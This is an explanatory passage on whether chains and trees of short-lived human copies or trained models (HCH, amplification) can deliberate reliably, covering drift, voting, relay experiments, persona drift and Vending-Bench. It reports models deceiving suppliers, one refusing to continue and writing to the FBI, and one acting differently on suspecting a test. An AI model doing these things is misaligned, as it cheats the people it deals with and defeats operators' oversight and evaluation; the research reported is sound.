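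It could help if the original agreed beforehand that some copies would not know they are short-lived copies, as Hanson's workers agree to undetectable simulations. But a person who remembers agreeing to this has good reason to suspect they are one of those copies.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2004 that someone who knows that exact duplicates share their present state of mind should think they are equally likely to be any one of them. Suppose the original really does sit down at a terminal after the scan, and 1,111,111 copies remember the same morning. Any of them who knows the plan should put their chance of being the original at about one in 1.1 million. To prevent this reasoning, the designer would have to hide the project from the original as well, and would lose the informed consent that made the scan acceptable.

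Even then, instant replies in a familiar voice would reveal the secret unless the designer delayed and rewrote them. Concealment is hopeless in the 2012 workshop because it contains an infinitely powerful computer, which no ordinary room does. A copy that discovered the lie might also answer out of spite, as the critic feared the prisoner in the box would. If the copy never discovered it, false beliefs about the world would be a poor basis for its authoritative answer about how to treat minds like its own.

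A designer who tells copies the truth about their short lives could make it less frightening by saving each copy's final state instead of deleting it, and by saying so at the start. Hanson notes that running a retired emulation very slowly costs little, so a copy might have some prospect of continuing. The designer should make that promise only if someone intends to keep it.

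## What a short time limit per copy fixes and what it leaves

Ending copies after two hours may frighten them, but it protects them from the slow changes that make a century of deliberation risky. Each reset removes tiredness, boredom and any change in values since the scan. It can't repair a flaw in the saved state, and it erases whatever the last copy had learned.

### One node from start to finish

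A node begins when a copy wakes up in the state the person was in when scanned. Shulman thinks an emulated worker might produce several times as much on tasks that take less than about an hour if it always started from the person's best saved state.

Every copy also has to come to terms with its situation from scratch when it wakes up. A designer could avoid this by letting one copy wake up, ask questions and calm down, then saving its state and starting all the others from there, so that they remember having already heard the news. But every copy would then inherit whatever the first one told itself to calm down, for example that copies don't matter.

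The copy then reads its question and any notes. It has no resentment toward the question and no attachment to a theory from yesterday's work, but it needs time to catch up, and the notes may leave out something their writer thought too obvious to mention. If reading takes half an hour, a copy with two hours still has 90 minutes to think, while a copy with 15 minutes runs out of time before it finishes reading.

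The reset doesn't help much once the copy is working. Attention can still decline within the first half-hour, and a few minutes of thought can harden an opinion. The time limit restricts how far these changes go, but it also leaves less time to recover from them. Consulting other copies doesn't give the working copy a rest or a different point of view.

When the copy finishes its answer and stops, anything it didn't write down is lost, including things that are hard to put into words, such as a feeling that an argument is weak somewhere. A person with a century could sleep on that feeling and find the weak point a week later, but a copy with five minutes left has to either mention a vague doubt or leave it out.

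### A chain of workers and one long life

Notes let short-lived workers tackle a task that none of them could finish alone. In a scheme that Ought calls iteration, each 15-minute worker receives the task, the number of workers still to come and the previous worker's partial answer. With three workers, the scheme looks like this:

*f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))*

Here *x* is the task and *H* is a worker. The innermost *H* goes first, with a blank page and two workers still to come, and the outermost *H* goes last and gives the final answer.

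A hundred such workers provide 25 hours of thought. A single person thinking for that long would carry forward everything that happened along the way, including moods, hunches and growing impatience, whereas each worker in the chain receives only the page. This prevents tiredness from passing between workers, but they can still pass on conclusions, some of which may be about what matters.

Suppose the 40th worker decides that animal suffering counts for very little and writes two pages of reasons. The 50th worker shortens this to one line to save space. The 60th still has the original person's sympathy for animals and finds the line surprising, but has only 15 minutes and no record of the reasons. If this worker accepts the line, the project will follow the changed values, even though every worker started with the original ones.

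A chain has one advantage over a single long life, because each fresh worker can compare the notes with the person's original views. For example, suppose each worker moves the position in the notes by one random step. After 10,000 workers, the notes are typically 100 steps from the start if nobody corrects them, but only about 2.3 steps if each worker also moves them 10 percent of the way back towards the person's original view.

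Pushing back works less well against a shared bias. If every worker moves the notes one step in the same direction but also moves them 10 percent of the way back to the start, the notes settle ten steps away. Workers who push back will also undo real discoveries that they don't have time to understand. So a chain whose workers trust the notes can learn a lot, but it can also drift as a single person would. If the workers keep returning to their first opinion instead, the chain stays near where it started and learns little.

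Long chains also lose details. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of dropping a caveat from the notes, the caveat has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 handovers (0.99<sup>100</sup>). A century of continuous thought in two-hour shifts would take about 438,000 copies. For the caveat to have an even chance of lasting that long, the risk of losing it at each handover would have to be about one in 630,000.

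Ought points out that a chain of workers is even less like a single mind if they can edit or delete old text, because a person who changes their view usually remembers having held the old one. Keeping every version would solve this only if someone had time to read them.

An HCH tree can contain chains like this even though every node starts fresh. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a copy that makes partial progress on a question, then passes it to another copy and asks for more. A designer who resets every copy but lets the copies build on each other's work still has to watch for drift in what they write.

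### Ten minutes each on a maths problem

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a test of note-passing. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in turns on math puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

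The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, over 288 turns, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One person working alone for 72 minutes on each problem would probably have solved many of them. But the turns were spread unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so some problems may have gone unsolved because nobody continued them. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They didn't make a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice.

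The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem without solving it. One line of their program treated the first digit of each number as if it hadn't appeared, and the error was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a fairly complicated program, and no player could do that in ten minutes.

One player later recalled opening some problems to find a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had separated out a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began labelling their notes and crossing out dead ends so that others would know what to skip. A reader suggested that every few turns one player should only tidy the notes, and players in at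 least one document had already come up with this.

A copy that inherits an elegant moral theory might stop looking for alternatives too soon. Goldhaber and Evans mention research in which people could pass on only a little information about how to use a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too early.

Copies of one person would probably understand each other's notes better than these players did, because they would recognize their own shorthand and could guess what a vague note meant. The player who recalled the ten-page document compared the relay to returning to one's own unfinished project. But 41 strangers missed the faulty line even though they had different blind spots. If the original person tended to overlook that kind of mistake, 41 copies would be even less likely to find it.

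### Judging an argument one step at a time

Goldhaber and Evans's players could see the whole problem. Ought (2020) later tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can jointly tell if its conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step. At least four judges who hadn't read the review then rated how likely each step's conclusion was to be true. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

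With no evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the full argument, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69 percent of the time. Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time. But Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the results, and three other rules gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent. Judges did almost as well (65 percent) with simpler arguments that left out the intermediate claims, so the experiment doesn't show that more layers help.

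Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read. On average, they rated most of the false claims as more likely true than not. A node that checks other nodes' answers would need to resist the tendency to believe them.

Some of the mistakes happened because the necessary context didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one had finished college. No 200-character quotation made their age clear, although anyone who read the whole review would have known it.

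Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. In one case, a reviewer was glad that a banned film's artistic view of history had spread. The argument concluded that the reviewer was glad the film's political message had spread, and each smaller claim seemed to support this. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Under one of the rules, the group wrongly accepted nine claims, and missing evidence contributed to eight of these mistakes.

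A two-hour copy would avoid many of these errors by reading the review, which takes only a few minutes, but would face them again with material too long to read in two hours, such as the whole literature on population ethics. Ought had warned that a tree could go wrong without any worker making a visible mistake, because nobody sees the whole. It suggested letting workers inspect a record of the entire tree, but that record would also be too long for one worker to read, so they would have to divide up that job too.

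### Why a majority of copies may not help

A conclusion that depends on more steps is more likely to have one that fails. If each of ten decisions has an independent 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. Requiring every step to pass a check can cause true claims to be rejected, especially those with many steps. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 5 percent of the time, a true claim with four steps passes 81 percent of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 8 percent of the time.

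Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several runs of an agent into a group that fails less often than a single run. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of agents that are right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three agents is right about 90 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 11 is right about 99 percent of the time.

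For a failure probability *p*, a majority of three fails if exactly two of them fail or all three do:

*3p²(1 − p) + p³*

With *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent. In a tree of 1,111,111 nodes, voting would reduce the expected number of bad answers from about 11,000 to about 330.

This calculation works only if the runs fail independently. If the person has a mistaken belief that gives the wrong answer to one question in a hundred, all three copies will get that question wrong. They will agree with each other, and the majority will still fail 1 percent of the time. A mixture of causes falls in between:

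| Cause of failure | One copy fails | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance events within each run | 1% | 0.03% |
| Shared starting state | 1% | 1% |
| Chance events (0.9%) and shared state (0.1%) | 1% | 0.12% |

In the last case, even a thousand voters could not bring the failure rate below 0.1 percent.

Exact copies may not vary at all. If the emulation contains no randomness and three copies read the same words, they will write the same answer, so the second and third copies would add no information. To get different answers, the designer has to change something, such as the wording of the question or the day of the scan. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so copies from scans taken on different days might well give different answers, which could expose those that depend on a passing mood. But the copies would still share beliefs the person had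 held since childhood.

Majority voting raises the error rate on questions that the person usually gets wrong. If each run independently fails 60 percent of the time, a majority of three fails 65 percent of the time. An alignment researcher raised this objection to Christiano's idea, then suggested that the idea had the narrower purpose of catching rare lapses in which an agent stops trying to help, rather than answering questions that are too hard for the agent.

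In Christiano's scheme, three agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. If one agent has gone wrong, the other two can outvote it even if their proposals differ, as long as they recognize each other's proposals as good.

Spotting a bad answer is difficult when a question has many good ones. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree, nobody can tell which answer is bad, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent. Copies of one person should agree more easily than strangers would, but they would also agree more easily on a shared mistake.

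If the discussion uses 30 minutes of a two-hour limit, each copy also has a quarter less time to think about the question. On a task with several stages, the copies need a plan that they all understand. Otherwise the group may adopt a plan that only one copy can carry out, which leaves the group unprotected if that copy fails later.

### Whether two weeks would be enough

A longer limit would leave more time for reading and discussion. One writer who examined whether HCH would give good answers imagined nodes that run for about two weeks, and was still pessimistic. The writer argued that history suggests people on average make little philosophical progress in two weeks. If the person is in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy will be in it too. The copies will divide up the problem and interpret the answers accordingly, even if they are trying hard to change their minds.

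The writer also worried about attractors, patterns of messages that tend to reproduce themselves as copies respond to each other. For example, a copy who reads a very sad message might write a sad question to the next copy, who does the same. Other possible attractors are a particular way of framing the problem, an argument that everyone should be working on something else, or a joke that each copy wants to share.

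A lasting attractor has to repair itself, because each copy changes the message a little. A sad message with a few words altered is still sad, so the next copy's response will probably be sad too. Small changes would ruin something like a precise pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people. The writer therefore expected lasting attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. Such attractors could lower the quality of answers without anyone intending harm.

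A commenter defended imitating human thinkers in general, arguing that if people could solve a problem through ordinary research, a reliable imitation of them should also solve it given enough rounds. If the imitation would reach strange conclusions, human researchers might well do the same, since they also influence each other for years. In a two-week round, a copy could spend one week learning the earlier results and the other adding to them. If that wasn't enough, the designer could allow longer rounds.

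The commenter also showed how the wording of the question can let progress build up from copy to copy. The top copy is asked for the most useful thoughts it could have in, say, a thousand rounds. It asks a second copy for the most useful thoughts from 999 rounds, studies the reply and improves on it. The second copy asks a third for the thoughts from 998 rounds, and so on, until the last copy just thinks for its two weeks and writes down its thoughts.

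The original writer agreed that ordinary human history can also fall into attractors, but thought HCH was more vulnerable for three reasons. Every node has the same personality, which makes HCH a psychological "monoculture". The copies can pass on far less than a person carries from one day to the next. Each copy is also expected to produce an answer, whereas someone who goes to bed confused can wake up and continue. The commenter replied that an answer can be any useful set of thoughts, and that the tree could include several people, perhaps the whole AI safety research community.

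Another reader thought ordinary incompetence was a more likely problem than strange messages, because HCH is in effect a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at running bureaucracies.

Including several people is the best answer to the monoculture problem. Longer rounds help with learning, but a thousand two-week rounds still involve a thousand handovers, and a chain of handovers brings losses and drift. Lengthening the rounds to a year would reduce the number of handovers, but it would again give the copies time to become lonely, bored or set in their ways.

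Saving a new state after each period of learning has a similar drawback. It would let a million copies start work already knowing a subject that took one copy a month to learn. But if a designer did this every month for 50 years, the 600 periods would add up to one long life. The last saved state would have gone through 50 years of change, even if no copy started from it ran for more than two hours.

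### Other ways to organize the thinking

Longer sittings with rest and company would help most with lost context. A person who deliberates for a month, with full nights of sleep and friends to talk to, can learn a subject, drop a bad idea and recover from a bad day. But a month also gives their values some time to change. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* warns that an emulation would tend to drift from the original person unless someone took steps to prevent it, and would have to keep studying her to keep a perfect understanding of her goals. It can do this only while she is alive and willing, and she will be changing too.

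Mixed groups help with shared blind spots because their members are less likely to make the same mistakes, so voting works better. Members can also offer arguments that one person would never think of. They will take longer to understand each other's notes, and they may disagree about values as well as facts. A vote can settle what the group does, but the result is no longer what one particular person would conclude, so the designer has to decide whose values should count.

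Screening deals with flaws in the starting state, which neither resets nor voting can remove. If one scan in a hundred captures the person in a bad state, and testing detects 90 percent of these, the chance that an accepted scan is bad falls to about 0.1 percent. Screening is most useful for problems that show up within hours, such as exhaustion, panic or a dark mood, but it can't find a moral mistake that the testers also make.

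Stepwise approval is meant to prevent value drift. The person at each stage endorses the next, or may hand over to someone else they consider wiser. Christiano thinks these decisions need not be very hard, because they resemble deciding what to do tomorrow and then trusting tomorrow's self to carry on. He would also like the people to live in surroundings like those of real people, so that none of them has to wake up as a node. However, stepwise approval can miss slow drift, as can his formula for multiplying hourly losses. Consulting a copy saved on the first day would help, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* also mentions asking preserved minds about later choices. In a chain, that copy might need a month, rather than 15 minutes, to check the reasons behind a surprising conclusion in the notes.

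| Design | Main failure it addresses | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour resets | Tiredness, boredom and change inside one mind | Shared flaws, lost context, drift in the notes |
| Longer sittings with rest and company | Lost context and hurried answers | More time for values to change |
| Mixed groups | Shared blind spots | Slower handovers, disagreement about values |
| Screening of saved states | Bad moods, illness and exhaustion at the scan | Mistakes that the testers share |
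| Stepwise approval | Sudden changes in values | Slow drift |

A designer can combine these methods and choose a different time limit for each part of the work. A defender of HCH gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One copy could check the safety of a single neighbourhood and another its prices. Other copies could then assess each neighbourhood overall and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Two hours is plenty for any of these jobs, and a careless answer is easy to check. A critic replied that the example assumes problems divide up this neatly.

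House-hunting can mostly be divided into short tasks if the person already knows what they want from a house. Deciding what to want is harder to divide, because someone may have to keep many considerations in mind at once and notice how their own reactions change. In a tree of copies, this work falls mainly to those near the top. A designer could give those few copies weeks, with rest, company and a mixed group of people, and keep the two-hour limit for the million copies at the bottom that check facts and calculations.

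## When a trained model stands in for the human

Nobody can make an exact copy of a person, so any HCH tree built in practice would run on trained models. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* therefore advises readers to picture a corrigible assistant in each box rather than a human. Such an assistant tries to help its operator, accepts correction, and asks when it is unsure what the operator would approve of. The first one might be a question-answering system that has learned from Wikipedia and may reflect only briefly. Repeated amplification and distillation would then produce stronger assistants.

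According to the FAQ, the operator should expect these assistants to reason in ways the operator approves of, but not to think like the operator or reach the same conclusions. An assistant's answer therefore has authority because the operator, or other assistants the operator trusts, checked the reasoning, whereas the answer in Christiano's 2012 proposal had authority because it was the person's own. The operator's moods and tiredness then matter mainly while they are training or checking the assistant, but the assistant may be unstable in ways of its own.

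### What short samples can teach

Suppose developers train a model to imitate Hugh, using thousands of two-hour sessions in which he answers questions. The model will pick up whatever the sessions contain, including his blind spots and his habit of answering differently when a question is reworded. If Hugh gets careless in the second hour, a faithful imitation will too, even though the model doesn't get tired. Developers could prevent this carelessness by training only on the first hour.

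The model does not have the instabilities that come from having a body, such as the effects of missed sleep. It could still write like a lonely or exhausted person if the conversation led that way, because human writing contains many examples of both.

The sessions don't show what Hugh would be like after a year of deliberation, so a model that runs for that long has to extrapolate, and its behaviour may depend more on its other training than on Hugh. The model might stay cheerful when Hugh would have become bored and bitter. That might be an improvement, but the result would no longer be what Hugh would have concluded.

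Errors can also build up, because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose the model has a 0.1 percent chance per reply of writing something Hugh never would. If it always recovers at once, 1,000 replies will contain one such mistake on average. If the first mistake puts it permanently off course, about 368 of them will be wrong on average.

A tree of two-hour runs keeps each run to a familiar length, but the model can still face unfamiliar questions. After many rounds, the notes may contain ideas unlike anything in Hugh's sessions. The FAQ lists this kind of distributional shift among the problems researchers had not solved.

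### Whether a small error would wreck a simulated mind

Readers of Christiano's 2012 proposal later argued about how accurate a simulated person would have to be. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a small dose of LSD or damage to part of the frontal lobe can transform someone's behaviour and moral judgment. A simulation with a slight error might likewise behave like a different person. The post suggests that describing a mind precisely enough could be as hard as teaching a machine human values directly.

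Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model behaves very differently from the person, it will make bad predictions, and observers can quickly rule it out. Another reader added that randomly corrupting a computer's memory would also make it malfunction. A third accepted that some brain injuries have extreme effects, but said doctors can't predict them well in individual patients.

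Christiano's reply works for errors that show up in the observations, but less well for errors that build up slowly. If a model's values moved by a thousandth of a standard deviation per hour in a direction Hugh's would not, the shift over two hours would be 0.002 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly four million independent measurements at the start of the sessions and as many at the end. After a year of 5,840 waking hours, the shift would be almost six standard deviations.

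He also argued that designers should use a description of a mind only to point to an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", and not to define values. Small errors are less likely to spoil such an instruction. This helps if real people are still around to ask, but not if the simulated person has to supply the final answer alone.

### How a model's character shifts

Persona drift occurs when a model's behaviour moves away from the character that its developers or users gave it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift inside three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. This gave them a direction,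 the Assistant Axis, which they could use to track how much a model was behaving like its usual self.

Other AI models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with programming or writing. They drifted much further when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about whether AI is self-aware. A deliberator with questions about minds and value would spend a lot of time on subjects like the last two.

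Where the model's next reply fell on the axis depended more on the latest message than on the model's earlier position. The message's content explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in that placement, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a model that had been playing a criminal returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions. So a mistake need not keep a model outside that range permanently, although each message in a real conversation also depends on what came before.

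In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions. They collected 57 real work sessions with AI agents, mostly on programming, with up to 2,484 user messages each. At various points they copied the session so far and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. They discarded the copy afterwards, so the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual manner of an assistant.

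Of the 23 models that received the longest session studied, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Across all sessions, the drift appeared by the first tenth and then shrank slightly. Judges disagreed about whether there was any drift on average, so its size is uncertain. It also varies widely among recent models. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 lost almost none.

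These scores mostly concern how a model presents itself. A model that names Python as its favourite language after a day of programming has not acquired new values. *ContextEcho* therefore provides good evidence that long work can change a model's self-presentation, but not much about what the model would decide on a moral question.

A model prompted to imitate a person may have a more serious problem. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports on three models instructed to be cold or sarcastic for 100 turns. The cold personas became warmer, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially in two of the three models. Each model was returning to its own default. This may happen because the original instruction loses influence as the conversation gets longer, an effect described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

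An assistant model prompted to imitate a person tends to return to the assistant's stable character rather than the person's. If Hugh is a blunt critic, the model imitating him might gradually become polite and agree too easily. Training a model on Hugh's own answers might preserve his character better than prompting does, but that would need a separate long test.

### Models in conversation with themselves

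In an HCH tree, copies of a model would read each other's messages. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models (2025) describes what happened when researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them to talk about whatever they wanted. In at least 90 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

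Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not trained the model to behave this way. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with slightly more enthusiasm than the other. If enthusiasm grew by 10 percent every turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns (1.1<sup>30</sup>), even though no single reply would look like a breakdown.

The pattern was rarer when the model had a specific task or role, as in automated safety tests, but it still reached this state within 50 turns about 13 percent of the time. Later training seems to have reduced it further. *Section 5*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists less spiritual behaviour among that model's improvements over Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

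Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for similar patterns in other models. Two copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The debates began similarly, but each model moved towards its own style, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs ended similarly.

One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it seems. For each model, they measured the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the most similar model, then divided it by the spread of its own final replies. They took scores above one as a sign that the models ended in separate regions. But this ratio cannot fall below one, and two models with identical patterns of replies would score about two. Four of the eight scores they report were below two, so the repeated runs are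 better evidence that the models ended in separate regions.

Different models often influenced each other unequally when paired. Claude Haiku changed its partners' style more than they changed its own, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A designer who mixes models to avoid shared blind spots may therefore end up with a group that mostly sounds like its most influential member.

### A year of running a vending machine

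Having an agent run a business tests whether it can keep pursuing a goal. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and required them to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Every model had runs that went wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived, declared the business closed, and wrote to the FBI about the continuing fee. When later asked to carry on, it insisted that the business no longer existed.

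Most of these failures began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery, which the model then treated as a crisis. Full memory did not explain them well. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Current models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The table shows recent averages, some of them from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It compares them with an estimate, cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000:

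| Model | Money after one year, from $500 | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run lasts 60 to 100 million tokens, or pieces of words, and that top models use their tools consistently throughout. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 200 tokens a minute, saying that many would take seven to eleven months without a break. But the model can see only the latest 69,000 tokens, less than six hours of speech, and must rely on notes for the rest. The agent therefore resembles a series of workers who each stay briefly and leave notes for the next, more than one person who remembers the whole run.

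An agent can stay coherent for a year and still show poor judgment or act in ways its operator would reject. Even the best model in the table earned only about a quarter of what a strong human strategy could. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, for example by inventing past prices or keeping goods they had not paid for.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect its behavior over a long run. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, and finished twelfth. Its suspicion may have caused this caution, though it could have bought cautiously anyway. A model standing in for a human deliberator might similarly respond to what it thinks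 is being tested instead of the question.

Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models each started five companies with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Many sensible people would also lose money in the first three days of a new business, so we can infer little about stability from the losses.

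### Remedies, and the comparison with fatigue

Lu and colleagues tested a remedy called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. At selected layers of the network, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

*h → h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)*

Here *v* is the direction of the axis, *h·v* is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 where it is.

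Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. However, those replies came from prompts that deliberately gave the model a harmful character. Such prompts had originally worked 65 to 88 percent of the time, so more than a quarter of them would still succeed. The evidence on drift without an attack comes from a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models gave safer answers. None of the models was a frontier system. Developers imitating Hugh would also need to find an axis for him, since this one would pull the model towards a generic assistant.

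Ding and colleagues found that a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner of nearly every model they tried. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some test questions were about preferences, so the reminder partly supplied the answers. Summarizing the earlier conversation to save space, which many agents do automatically, made almost no difference across 169 cases.

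Letting the models stop had a clearer effect. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 could end their conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. In the original *Vending-Bench*, giving a small model a larger memory made its results worse.

Some of this resembles human fatigue. People watching Mackworth's clock also did better after an interruption, and both people and models can lose track of a goal when other things compete for attention. But human fatigue builds up with effort and fades with rest, whereas a model's drift in long work sessions appeared early and did not grow. An idle hour would not change the drift, because the model would continue from the same text.

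The clearest difference between the model and a person comes from a control in *ContextEcho*, in which transcripts of unrelated work shifted a model's manner about as much as the real session did. A person doesn't become exhausted by reading a record of someone else's work. The model was responding to the kind of text it was given, much as people talk differently in an office and at a funeral.

A time limit in hours is therefore a poor safeguard for a trained model. A designer should limit how much text each run accumulates, watch for subjects that cause drift, and compare the model's answers with those of a fresh copy that has seen only the question. If the answers differ, someone has to check whether the model learned something during the longer run or only changed its manner.
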